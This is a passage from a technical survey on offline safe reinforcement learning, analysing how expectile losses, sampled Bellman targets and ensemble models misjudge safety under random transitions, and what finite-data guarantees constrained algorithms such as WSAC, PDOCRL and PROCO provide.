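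The disadvantage of freezing the target is that the updates no longer descend a single fixed loss. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites known examples where semi-gradient updates diverge when they combine a linear function class with data from another policy. It also describes an alternative that still minimises a loss but removes the variance from it. The learner fits a second function to predict V(s′) from s and a, uses that function's mean squared error to estimate the variance, and subtracts γ² times the estimate from the loss. In the example, the corrected loss is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the true values and 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 for the fit with B at 0.75, so the true values now have the lower loss.

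*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies each sampled residual by a weight that depends on the state and action, then averages the products. Because the individual residuals are not squared, V(s′) enters linearly and one recorded next state is enough. For the correct function, the average is zero whatever the weights are. For the fit with B at 0.75, a weight function that selects only B reveals a residual of 0.25. Both approaches require the learner to minimise over one function while maximising over another, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* notes that the minimisation is generally nonconvex when the value function is nonlinear.

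None of this is necessary under deterministic dynamics, because V(s′) has no variance once s and a are known, so the squared sampled residual equals the squared Bellman residual. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls double sampling redundant for deterministic systems for this reason. The one exception is a target that uses a single randomly drawn next action instead of an average or minimum, because the draw adds variance. A method that minimises squared residuals can therefore work perfectly in a deterministic simulator but give wrong values for the icy bridge, where transitions are random.

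### Expectiles that select good luck

Even with a frozen target, random transitions can cause problems for expectile regression, because it moves away from the conditional mean to find the best recorded action. The simplest implementation uses one network and fits Q(s, a) by expectile loss to r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the recorded next action. Kostrikov and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it because the target varies with the next state as well as the next action. A high target may come from what they call a "lucky" sample, in which an ordinary action happened to lead to a good state.

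Implicit Q-learning uses two losses so that the expectile can respond only to differences between actions. The least-squares fit of Q(s, a) first averages over transitions, and the expectile loss then compares the recorded actions.

With safety values, the loss is reversed and selects low values, so good luck makes a dangerous state look safe. Suppose that every recorded action in a state leads to a violation with probability p, at a cost of 1. No choice of action helps, and the correct value is p. The two-loss method returns p, because all actions have the same Q and the expectile of a constant is that constant. A single network with the reversed loss returns a value f that satisfies

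f/(1 − f) = [(1 − τ)/τ] × p/(1 − p).

At τ = 0.9, the single network underestimates the odds of harm by a factor of 9, and at τ = 0.99 by a factor of 99. With τ = 0.9, it estimates a violation probability of one half as 0.1, and the icy bridge's 2 per cent as 0.23 per cent. The error grows with each random step. If harm requires two coin tosses in a row to go wrong, the true probability is 0.25, but the network gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

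*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument for two losses in random environments, but its own method, which learns by interaction, uses the single-network loss. The method lowers τ steadily from near 1 to 0.5 during training, so the expectile becomes an ordinary mean and its bias toward lucky outcomes fades. An offline method that keeps τ at 0.9 throughout lacks this correction.

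FISOR uses the two-loss order, so its reversed expectile selects among actions rather than outcomes. This order still depends on Q averaging over transitions. Steering angles are continuous, so a driver almost never repeats exactly the same action in the same state, and least squares has to average over similar actions instead. Unlimited data makes this possible, but with a finite log, a sufficiently flexible network would memorise the outcome in each tuple, and the expectile would again select lucky outcomes.

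### The labels in MoViL

The state labels in Wang and Zhang's method MoViL mix actions and transitions in a similar way. Let q(s, a) be the probability that action a produces a positive label, meaning that it causes no violation and leads into the previous set of viable states. Apart from the correction for recorded safe runs, the share of positive labels at a state is the average of q(s, a) over the recorded actions. The state network receives only s, so it cannot distinguish negative labels caused by a bad action from those caused by an unlucky transition.

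The table compares two states that differ greatly in safety. In the first, half the recorded actions are always safe and the rest are never safe. In the second, every action is safe half the time.

| Quantity | Half the actions always safe | Every action safe half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State network at τ = 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| State network after calibration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
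| Scores of individual actions | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Failure probability of the best action | 0 | 0.5 |

The state network is trained with a weighted cross-entropy loss, which for yes-or-no labels has the same minimiser as the expectile loss. As τ approaches 1, the output approaches 1 wherever positive labels have nonzero probability. In a deterministic system, an output near 1 means that a safe recorded action exists, but when transitions are random, as on ice, it may mean only that a risky action sometimes turns out well.

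MoViL then calibrates the output, which removes the effect of τ, and keeps the state if the estimated share is at least 0.1. With an exact fit, τ therefore doesn't affect which states remain, so a less extreme value would not help. The problem is that the label combines actions and transitions before the network is trained on it. Both states in the table stay in the set, as would a state in which every action fails nine times out of ten.

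MoViL also has action-level networks, which do distinguish them. Wang and Zhang train these after the sequence of sets is complete, using the same kind of label and unweighted cross-entropy. The networks receive both s and a, so they estimate q(s, a) itself. An always-safe action passes the threshold of 0.99. Every action in the coin-toss state fails, so the policy there takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

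But this correction covers only the next transition, because the action-level network relies on the state network for everything after it. Suppose an action leads with certainty, and without a violation, to the coin-toss state. That state is still in the learned set, so the action gets a score of 1 and passes. At the next step, no action passes, and half the trips fail whatever the policy does.

A learner could address this by following the order of implicit Q-learning. In each round, it would first fit q(s, a) with the unweighted loss, then keep a state only if some recorded action has a score close to 1. The coin-toss state would leave the set in the first round, and the action leading to it would fail this test in the next. The learner would need an action-level network in every round instead of only at the end, and small errors in scores near 1 would matter more.

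### The barrier update in V-OCBF

V-OCBF, a method by Tayal and colleagues, learns a control barrier function from a fixed dataset. Such a function separates safe states from the rest, and a controller uses it to change a proposed action as little as necessary to keep the system in the safe set. In the sign convention for violations, V-OCBF's training target is the same discounted maximum of h(s) and V(s′) as in FISOR. But V-OCBF has no action-value network and fits V(s) directly to the target with the reversed expectile loss. The target varies with both the recorded action and the random transition, so the expectile favors low values whether they come from the action or the transition, although Tayal and colleagues present the update as inspired by implicit Q-learning.

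For example, a van might be half a metre inside its lane, with every recorded action having the same probability p of putting it one metre outside and otherwise leaving it where it is. With γ close to 1, the targets are about 1 and −0.5. An ordinary mean turns positive, marking the state as unsafe, once p exceeds one third. The reversed expectile stays negative until p exceeds 82 per cent at τ = 0.9, and 98 per cent at τ = 0.99. At p = 0.5, the mean is 0.25, but the expectile at τ = 0.9 is −0.35, which would imply a safety margin of 35 centimetres.

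Tayal and colleagues write that random disturbances can produce optimistic next states, and that a strict optimum over recorded outcomes would overfit to them. They regard the expectile as the remedy because it gives less weight to a single extreme outcome. It does give less weight than a strict optimum would, but it still favours lucky outcomes, even with unlimited data.

Their experiments are consistent with this analysis but do not settle it. On a simulated car with deterministic motion, the share of safe episodes rose from 96.5 per cent at τ = 0.5 to 98.3 per cent at τ = 0.99. On three simulated robots, average cost was zero up to τ = 0.9, but at τ = 0.99 it rose to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.27, and reward fell. Tayal and colleagues attribute the rise in cost to random transitions. However, they varied τ and not the amount of noise, and an extreme expectile also magnifies ordinary fitting errors.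 In a separate test, they added noise to the car's controls during deployment and found little loss of safety. The training data contained no such noise, so this test does not show how the update handles random transitions.

The controller also averages in the wrong place. It relies on a dynamics model that Tayal and colleagues fit by least squares, which under noise predicts the mean next state. The value of that mean state generally differs from the average value of the possible next states. For example, if a car on ice is equally likely to slide left or right, the mean next state is straight ahead, and a barrier function evaluated along that path can miss the hazards on both sides.

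### When the target contains a maximum

Even ordinary least squares with a frozen target can miss the intended backup if the formula applies a maximum to an average. Suppose the intended backup is max{h(s), E[V(s′)]}, but the method computes max{h(s), V(s′)} from each tuple and averages the results. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least as large as the intended value. If E[V(s′)] is above h(s), the gap is the average amount by which V(s′) falls below h(s), counting zero when it does not. If E[V(s′)] is below h(s), the gap is the average amount by which V(s′) rises above h(s), again counting zero when it does not. There is no gap if all possible next values lie on the same side of h(s).

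In the chain that ends at h = +2 or h = −3, the middle state gets a value of 0 instead of −0.5, and recording the same transition more times does not change this.

The convergence proof of Rao and colleagues, whose safety backup has the average inside the maximum, assumes that the mean of the sampled target, given everything learned so far, equals the exact backup (Assumption 1). A target computed from one random next state violates this assumption whenever the gap is positive. The assumption holds if the action and the adversary's disturbance together determine the next state, because a single sample then gives the exact backup. It generally fails for a log of driving on ice, where the disturbance is random and unrecorded.

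The resulting error in the safety value is cautious, because the regression converges to the outer-average value instead of the lower inner average. Rao and colleagues' joint value, which caps predicted reward at the safety margin, has a minimum in the corresponding place, so sampling makes it too low. With no immediate reward, a margin of 1, and a next joint value of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the term that the discount factor multiplies should be min{1, 1} = 1. Averaging the sampled minima gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The learner would then undervalue an action because its outcomes vary, even though their average reaches the cap.

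The repair is to estimate the average before applying the nonlinear function. A separate network M(s, a) learns E[V(s′)] by least squares with V frozen. Its target is linear in V(s′), so one next state per tuple is enough. The learner then computes

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), M(s, a)}

without further sampling. An error in M cannot grow on the way, because a maximum changes by at most as much as its arguments. The same approach works for the joint value if M predicts the next joint value.

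For safety, however, recovering the intended backup may be worse than missing it. In the chain, the repair lowers the middle state's value from 0 to −0.5, even though half of all trajectories from that state violate the constraint. If the aim is the expected worst violation, the recursion that stores the highest violation so far is a better choice. Its value appears only inside an average, so least squares with a frozen target recovers it from single sampled next states, without M.

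Taking the minimum over actions causes a related bias even when transitions are deterministic, because the fitted values contain errors. Omura and colleagues demonstrated this bias for rewards in a small decision process. They added random noise to the values before taking the maximum, and the estimates settled above the true optimum. For costs, the minimum makes estimates too low. If two actions both have a true cost value of 1 and independent errors of +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, the smaller estimate averages 0.85. More data reduces this bias by reducing the fitting errors, but it has no effect on the bias from max{h(s), V(s′)}, which comes from the random transitions.

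## Finite-data guarantees: completeness, coverage and constraint error

A regression with the right loss recovers the intended backup given unlimited data, but only approximates it given a finite dataset. Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the predicted cost. The size of that error depends on how well the fitted function satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and how far the policy's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour.

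### From Bellman error to cost error

Fix a policy π and let Q be a fitted cost value. Its Bellman residual, also called the Bellman error, is

ξ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

The true cost value Q^π has no Bellman error. Subtracting its equation from the one for Q gives

Q − Q^π = ξ + γP^π(Q − Q^π) = ξ + γP^πξ + γ²(P^π)²ξ + …

The error at the start is therefore the discounted sum of the Bellman errors that π meets along the way. Let d^π be the share of discounted time that π spends at each state-action pair. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so on average over starting states

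estimated cost − true cost = E_{d^π}[ξ] / (1 − γ).

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this identity to bound the error. The learner has no data from π, so it can only control ξ under the distribution of the dataset, d^D. Let ε be the root mean square of ξ on that distribution, and let C be the largest value of d^π/d^D over all pairs. Then

|E_{d^π}[ξ]| ≤ √(E_{d^π}[ξ²]) ≤ √(C E_{d^D}[ξ²]) = √C ε.

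The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the root mean square. The second replaces each weight d^π by C d^D, which is at least as large. Together with the identity, this gives

|estimated cost − true cost| ≤ √C ε / (1 − γ).

C is the coverage coefficient. If C = 25, no state-action pair is more than 25 times as common under the policy as in the data. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the error bound is √25 × 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the cost limit is also 10, a policy with an estimated cost of 0 may have a true cost equal to the limit, and one with an estimated cost of 10 may have a true cost of 20.

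This can happen if the pairs π visits make up 4 per cent of the data, in the same proportions as under π, and Q has a Bellman error of −0.1 at those pairs and none elsewhere. The root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is then √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02, but Q underestimates the policy's total cost by 0.1 × 100 = 10. The error on the data is small because 96 per cent of the data comes from pairs that π never visits.

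For a suitable fitting method, Jiang and Xie bound ε by a constant times V_max √(log(|F|/δ)/n). Here V_max is the largest possible total, |F| is the number of functions in the class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and n is the number of tuples. If costs are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, and reaching ε = 0.02 takes about 25 million tuples times log(|F|/δ) and the square of the constant. Reducing the cost error from 10 to 1 takes a hundred times as many tuples.

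These numbers are large, but importance sampling, the main older alternative, scales far worse. It reweights whole trajectories by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than the data-collecting policy was. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the recorded action at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 2^100. The bound above only requires the data to cover states and actions, not whole trajectories, because many trajectories pass through the same states.

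Positive and negative Bellman errors can also cancel, because the identity averages them. Jiang and Xie describe smaller coverage coefficients that use this cancellation. For example, if the cost value is linear in some features, the data only need to cover the policy's average feature vector. However, the resulting guarantee applies only to the total cost from the start. Values in individual states can be further off, which matters for CPQ and BCRL, which both compare individual values with a limit or a budget.

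### The same bound for worst violations

The argument carries over to the discounted worst-violation backup. For a fixed policy, let ξ now be the difference between Q(s, a) and

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ E[max{h(s), Q(s′, a′)}],

and let D be the absolute difference between Q and the exact solution. As in the contraction proof for this backup, the maximum cannot expand errors, so

D ≤ |ξ| + γP^πD.

Unrolling this inequality as before shows that D, averaged over starting states, is at most √C ε/(1 − γ). The same bound holds if the average is taken inside the maximum.

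The maximum may pass on one error and block another, so the proof can no longer rely on errors cancelling and must use absolute values. Blocking can also make the true error much smaller than the bound. If the backup includes a minimum over actions, errors may spread through whichever action has the largest discrepancy, so C must cover every policy that might choose such actions.

For an expected-cost limit, γ is part of the task, so it can stay at 0.99. But the worst-violation value regains its intended meaning only as γ approaches 1, and the error bound weakens as γ increases. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lets FISOR detect certain violations about ten times further ahead, but it also multiplies the error bound by ten, which takes a hundred times as much data to offset. At γ = 1, the bound is infinite for any finite dataset.

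### Realizability and Bellman completeness

So far we have assumed that the fit achieves a small ε. Realizability, the assumption that the function class contains the right answer, would be enough in ordinary regression but is not enough for repeated Bellman backups, even with unlimited data.

Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every cost is 0, so the true cost value is 0 in both states. The function class consists of all functions with value w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, which includes the true value function at w = 0. If both states are equally common in the data, the regression target is 2γw in each, and each round of least squares multiplies w by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 1.188, so 20 rounds multiply any initial error by about 31. Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with showing in 1996 that fitted values can diverge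 in this way.

The fit fails because the backup gives both states the same value, and the zero function is the only one in the class that does that. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring the backup of every function in the class to also be in the class. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to a 2008 analysis by Munos and Szepesvári. It also cites a 2022 proof by Foster and co-authors that realizability and bounded coverage coefficients are not enough for learning from a reasonable amount of data.

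Enlarging a function class can make it incomplete. In the two-state example, the class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding the other multiples of (1, 2) makes it incomplete and allows the fit to diverge. Allowing any pair of values makes it complete again. A larger neural network may therefore contain a better approximation of the true cost value but still produce a worse fit, because it also contains more functions whose backups it cannot represent.

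### What noise and a cost critic add

When transitions are deterministic, a learner can evaluate a given policy by minimising the squared Bellman residual directly, which requires realizability but not completeness. Random transitions bias that loss. The usual remedies are a frozen target or a second fitted function, and both need a function class that can represent the Bellman backups.

Noise also changes which function classes are complete. Suppose a class contains every function that labels each state 0 or 1 to indicate whether a violation lies ahead. Without discounting, a deterministic backup of such a function also gives only 0 or 1. On the icy bridge, the backup gives 0.02, which no function in the class can represent.

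Some models of the dynamics guarantee completeness despite noise. In a linear Markov decision process, P(s′ | s, a) is the inner product of a known feature vector φ(s, a) and an unknown vector that depends on s′. The expectation of any function of s′ is then linear in φ, so if the costs are linear too, the class of linear functions is complete for the ordinary backup. This guarantee does not extend to the backup for the worst violation when the safety signal h is graded, because max{h(s), V(s′)} depends on s as well as s′, so its expectation is generally not linear in φ.

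A constrained problem requires both a reward critic and a cost critic, and the assumptions have to hold for both. A function class that works well for a smooth reward may be unable to represent the Bellman backups of a rare, abrupt cost. An error in the reward critic lowers the return, while an error in the cost critic can make the policy exceed its cost limit. The algorithm may also go through many intermediate policies during its search, and if it has to estimate the cost of each one, the data must cover them all.

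This last requirement is hard to meet when safety is at stake. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that records of cars driving off cliffs, for example, are likely to be scarce, and so studies whether completeness is enough when the data cover only one good policy. For linear classes, Che reports that it is, using a family of policies with slightly perturbed linear values.

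### Guarantees for constrained learning

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gave the first guarantee for learning under constraints from a fixed dataset. Its algorithm is a game between a policy and a penalty weight λ. In each round, fitted Q iteration finds a policy for the original objective plus λ times the constraint cost. A second regression, fitted Q evaluation, estimates that policy's constraint cost, and λ rises if the estimate exceeds the limit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee, now mainly of historical interest, assumes completeness and data that cover every policy.

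Later work tried to reduce the coverage requirement to a single policy. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) does so for linear decision processes. The algorithm searches over weightings of the recorded state-action pairs instead of evaluating each intermediate policy. The cost of a weighting is a weighted average, so updating the penalty does not require evaluating a policy outside the data. A separate condition requires the weighting to describe visits that some policy could produce. The recorded next state enters this condition linearly, so random transitions do not bias it.

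Hong and Tewari's policy comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε, with high probability. Both errors are on a per-step scale, so an ε of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 is a discounted total of 1. The required number of tuples is of order

C² d³ / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²),

apart from logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and φ is the margin by which some policy stays below every limit. With C = 25, d = 10 and φ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁶. So the theorem is useful for how the error scales, not for deciding how much data to collect. The learner must also know φ and an upper bound on C, although C depends on the optimal policy, which it has yet to find. If the algorithm aims slightly below the limits and the data cover two suitable policies, the constraints hold exactly.

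Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach with their algorithm WSAC. They keep λ fixed and penalise a policy only where its estimated cost exceeds that of a reference policy. The critics minimise weighted averages of Bellman residuals, which avoids completeness, but the classes must contain the reward and cost values of every policy. Compared with the reference policy, the extra cost per step is of order

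V_max C₂/√n + V_max/λ,

plus an optimisation error. C₂ is the root mean square of d^π/d^D over the data, where π is the reference policy, and it can stay small when the largest ratio is huge. Data from the reference policy itself have C₂ = 1, so the behaviour policy can always serve as the reference.

The last term does not shrink with more data. At γ = 0.99, λ must be 10,000 to reduce it to 0.01. The safety guarantee is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference is the recorded drivers, and they slid off the bridge on 2 per cent of trips, the learned policy is only guaranteed a cost close to theirs.

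Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods which adjust λ during training cannot do without coverage of all policies. Hong and Tewari's result is a counterexample in the linear case, and Ko and colleagues provide one for general function classes. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, also searches over weightings of the data, but keeps the policy as a separate variable. The data need to cover only an optimal policy. With high probability, the reward loss and the excess over each limit are both at most of order

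C √(log(size of the classes/δ)/n)

on the per-step scale.

That formula comes from an informal version of the theorem, and it seems to omit factors that matter in practice. Ko and colleagues allow value functions as large as (2 + 1/φ)/(1 − γ), and their corresponding theorem without constraints contains 1/(1 − γ). With that factor included, guaranteeing that a policy's discounted total cost exceeds its limit by at most 1 takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ tuples at C = 25 and γ = 0.99, not counting the logarithm and any dependence on φ.

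Ko and colleagues also show why realizability of the optimum is not enough for their method. They search for a saddle point, where neither the policy side nor the critic side can improve. Even if the classes contain an optimal policy, its visits and the relevant optimal values, a suboptimal policy can be part of a saddle point, because the restricted critic may have no function that shows the policy is suboptimal. They exclude this case by requiring the class to contain the values of all policies.

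| Result | Policies the data must cover | What the function classes must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | all | the backup of every function, for every policy |
| Hong and Tewari | an optimal policy | transitions and signals that are linear in known features |
| Wei and colleagues | the reference policy | values of all policies, and the reference policy's data weights |
| Ko and colleagues | an optimal policy | values of all policies, and an optimal policy's data weights |

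All four algorithms return a mixture, which randomly draws one of the policies found during training and follows it for the whole trip. The guarantees apply to the average over this random draw. If half of the policies have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 20, the mixture meets a limit of 10. But if an operator draws one policy and installs it in a whole fleet, there is a 50% chance that the fleet's average cost per trip will be twice the limit.

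### What partial coverage cannot deliver

Requiring the values of all policies is a strong assumption, and many practical methods fit only the optimal value Q\*. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability of Q\*, completeness and coverage of an optimal policy are together not enough.

Their counterexample starts with a choice between two actions, whose rewards are coin tosses with means of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The worse action leads to a random state in a large group A, and the better action leads to a random state in a large group B. All states in A lead to one final state, and all states in B lead to another. In the final state after B, the recorded action earns 1. In the final state after A, the recorded action earns 0, while one of two unrecorded actions earns 1 and the other −2.

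The optimal value is 1 in both final states, so a learner cannot tell from Q\* which intermediate states belong to which group. A learner that avoids unrecorded actions has to reach B, but it does not know which first action leads there. It could find out by comparing the two coin tosses, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. It could also look for an intermediate state that appears both as the outcome of a first action and as the start of a recorded second step, which takes about √|S| samples, where |S| is the number of states. With too few samples for either method, it can only guess, and it loses about half a unit of reward on average, however small Δ is. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, both methods take on the order of 10,000 samples, although the class contains only four functions and the coverage coefficient is at most 2.

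The construction depends on random transitions. If each first action always led to the same intermediate state, a few tuples would link the two steps. Recording whole trajectories would help in this simple version, but Liu and colleagues use a longer construction to extend the result to trajectory data.

The theorem shows that no algorithm, however much computation it uses, can work under these three assumptions alone with a number of samples independent of |S| and Δ. The theorem is about rewards, but it also applies to CMDPs, because a CMDP whose limit never binds is an ordinary reward problem. If we turn rewards into costs, it also covers the lowest achievable cost, which BCRL learns. An algorithm may estimate that cost almost exactly and still not find a policy that achieves it.

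The theorem is consistent with the guarantees of Wei and colleagues and Ko and colleagues, because their classes must contain the values of all policies. One such policy takes the recorded action in both final states, and its value is 0 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B. A class that contains this value function either reveals the grouping or has to be enormous. Liu and colleagues also prove positive results under extra conditions, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions. Another such condition is a penalty for departing from a given policy, but that guarantee applies to the penalised objective, not to the original reward.

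### Pessimism on reward and pessimism on cost

When the data are consistent with several possibilities, most offline methods plan for an unfavourable one. This is called pessimism, and its effect depends on the quantity it is applied to.

Even for reward alone, pessimism has two versions, which Liu and colleagues compare in an example. Suppose the data are consistent with two worlds. In the first, action x earns 1 and y earns 0. In the second, x earns 0.49 and y earns 0.51. One version chooses the action with the best worst case, which is x, and loses at most 0.02. The other acts optimally in the world with the lowest optimal value, which is the second. It therefore chooses y and loses 1 if the first world is real. Many methods that fit Q\* use the second version because Q\* does not provide the value of an arbitrary policy.

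Neither version makes a policy safe. Suppose a log contains 40 fast and 40 slow crossings of the icy bridge, all without a slide. Reward pessimism lowers the value of rarely recorded actions, but it treats these two alike because they are equally common, so the fast crossing keeps its higher value. Cost pessimism instead uses an upper bound on the risk. With 40 crossings and no slides, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of a slide is 7.2 per cent. If the maximum allowed risk is 5 per cent, cost pessimism rejects the fast crossing, although its true risk is 2 per cent. It also rejects the slow crossing, which has the same upper confidence limit because it was recorded just as few times.

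Amani and Yang combine the two kinds of pessimism in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty margin to the estimated cost of each action and allows only choices whose expected cost, including the margin, stays within the limit. Among these, it maximises a reward value reduced by another margin. They assume a known policy that is safe in every state, so that at least one choice is always allowed. In the bridge example, the slow crossing would be available only because it had been declared safe in advance.

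With high probability, the resulting policy meets the limit in every state and at every step, with no allowance for error. The price is a weaker guarantee on reward. Without constraints, the comparable bound is 2 times the sum of the uncertainty margins along the optimal policy's path. With them, the factor becomes

2 + 2H/(limit − cost of the known safe policy),

where H is the number of steps and the cost is the highest in any state. For H = 100, a limit of 0.1 and a safe policy that costs 0.05, the factor is 4,002. The bound also has to allow for uncertainty along the known safe policy's path, because the algorithm may fall back on it.

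The limit in this theorem applies to the expected immediate cost of each step, so estimating that cost needs no Bellman backup and random transitions cannot distort it. A limit on total cost is harder because safety margins accumulate through the backups. Suppose each estimated cost backup may be off by 0.1 in either direction, and the learner adds 0.1 to be safe. The fitted total cost is then never too low, but at γ = 0.99 it can be too high by up to 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. With a limit of 10, the learner could reject a policy whose true cost is zero.

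## Worst-case backups and corrected thresholds for gaps in the data

Even a dataset that covers every state and action a policy would visit records only one outcome per visit. If 2 per cent of fast crossings of the icy bridge end in a slide, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that 50 recorded crossings include no slides. The fitted value then indicates that the crossing is safe, whichever regression loss is used.

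A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the risk. If the true failure probability is p, then n visits all pass without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n, or 5.8 per cent for n = 50. Showing that the risk is below 2 per cent takes 149 failure-free visits, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The bound stays above zero for any finite n, so concluding that a violation is impossible requires an additional assumption about which outcomes can occur.

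### Planning for the worst next state

A robust backup builds in such an assumption. It replaces the recorded next state with the worst one in an uncertainty set U(s, a), which should contain every state that action a might lead to:

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over s′ in U(s, a) of V(s′)}.

This formula contains no average, so large margins on most trips cannot offset violations on a few. With a discount factor, the backup is a contraction, like the earlier discounted backups.

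If U(s, a) contains every possible next state, a non-positive undiscounted value means that some policy avoids violations with probability one. This is as strict as the viable sets of Wang and Zhang, which rule out any action that carries risk. The guarantee does not cover outcomes missing from U(s, a), so it depends on how a method constructs the set.

### PROCO: an ensemble as the uncertainty set

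*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets that contain no violations. Such data are common in robotics, where a supervisor stops the machine just before a collision. The log then contains states that are still safe but from which a violation is unavoidable. FISOR would label every recorded state −1 and fit a value of about −1 everywhere, so even the states where a violation is unavoidable would look feasible.

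Their method, PROCO, supplies the missing violations in four steps:

1. A large language model writes a cost function from a verbal description of the safety rule, with instructions to err on the side of caution. The function should flag all of up to 100 known violations and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe states. In one task, the rule prohibited coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard, and the final function flagged anything within 0.45 metres.
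2. PROCO trains seven models of the dynamics on the log and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. Together they form an ensemble.
3. Starting from recorded states, it simulates one step with slightly randomised actions and keeps only the simulations that contain a violation.
4. It fits the feasible value to the recorded and simulated data together.

The fourth step uses a conservative version of the feasible Bellman operator:

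(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), max over s′ in T(s, a) of min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where T(s, a) is the set of next states that the ensemble predicts. Xue and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction and that its solution is at least as high as the solution for any single model in the ensemble.

To prove that infeasible states get positive values, they also assume that the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the true next state is always among its predictions. The proof follows every model at every step, creating a tree of simulated paths, and calibration ensures that one of these paths is the real one. They further assume that every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, whatever the actions. With FISOR's signal values of −1 and 25 and γ = 0.99, that number can be at most 324, the same limit that discounting sets for FISOR.

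Under stochastic dynamics, the calibration assumption can fail however much data there is. Suppose a van skids on ice and ends up 1.5 metres to the left or right of the centre line with equal probability, still moving outwards, on a road whose edges are 2 metres from the centre. Both outcomes are safe at that moment but infeasible. In their main text, Xue and colleagues fit the models by squared error, so with enough data all five predict the mean of the two outcomes, a van driving along the centre line. The maximum over the five predictions is then the value of that harmless state. More data only makes the models agree more closely, because an ensemble's disagreement reflects a lack of data, not randomness. Averaging can also cause false alarms. If a van passes a parked lorry safely on either side, the mean prediction is a collision with the lorry.

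The implementation in the paper's appendix uses Gaussian models, which also learn the spread of the outcomes. In the skid example, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. About half of its draws fall within a metre of the centre, where the van never ends up, and 18 per cent fall beyond the road's edges. The draws beyond the edges reflect some danger, but the largest value among five random draws is not a worst case. Even if each model reproduced the icy bridge perfectly, five draws would include a slide less than 10 per cent of the time.

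The training loss also differs from the operator in the theorem. PROCO takes the worst predicted next state only for simulated data, and computes the ordinary target for recorded tuples from their one recorded next state. Where both kinds of data cover the same state and action, least squares averages their targets. If a recorded safe crossing has a target of −1 and a simulated slide has a target of 25, the average is −0.16 with 30 crossings per slide, so the crossing looks feasible, but 0.24 with 20 per slide, so it looks infeasible. Since PROCO discards simulations without violations, the ratio of crossings to slides depends on how many simulations it runs as well as on how likely a slide is.

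Xue and colleagues acknowledge that exact calibration is rare and prove a weaker bound that allows for model error. The proof relies on a lemma that a model error of δ per step, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, changes the probability of any event after t steps by at most tδ. The lemma is wrong as stated, because two coins with heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have a divergence of about 0.02, but their chances of heads differ by 0.1. The correct limit per step is √(δ/2), which is much larger than δ when δ is small. Even with a perfect model, the bound depends on the average of h at a single future time. A 2 per cent risk gives an average of −0.48, so the bound does not show that the state is dangerous.

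Another theorem states that adding PROCO never makes an unsafe state look meaningfully safer, whatever the model error. Its proof treats the expectile as a quantile, whose sign does not change when one positive value replaces another. At τ = 0.9, however, replacing 25 with 5 lowers the reversed expectile of −1 and 25 from 1.6 to −0.4, so the proof does not cover the loss that PROCO uses.

PROCO still helped considerably in experiments. On 17 simulated tasks with all violations removed from the data, FISOR alone exceeded the cost limit on every task, while FISOR with PROCO met it on 15. The average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 is the limit (ten units of cost per episode). The average normalised reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. In ablations, Xue and colleagues found that both the dynamics models and the cautious cost function contribute to the gain in safety.

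### A supremum missing from the training loss

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* also defines safety through the worst case, this time over disturbances d such as bumps in the road. If s′ is the next state that disturbance d produces, its theoretical backup is

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ sup over d of max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

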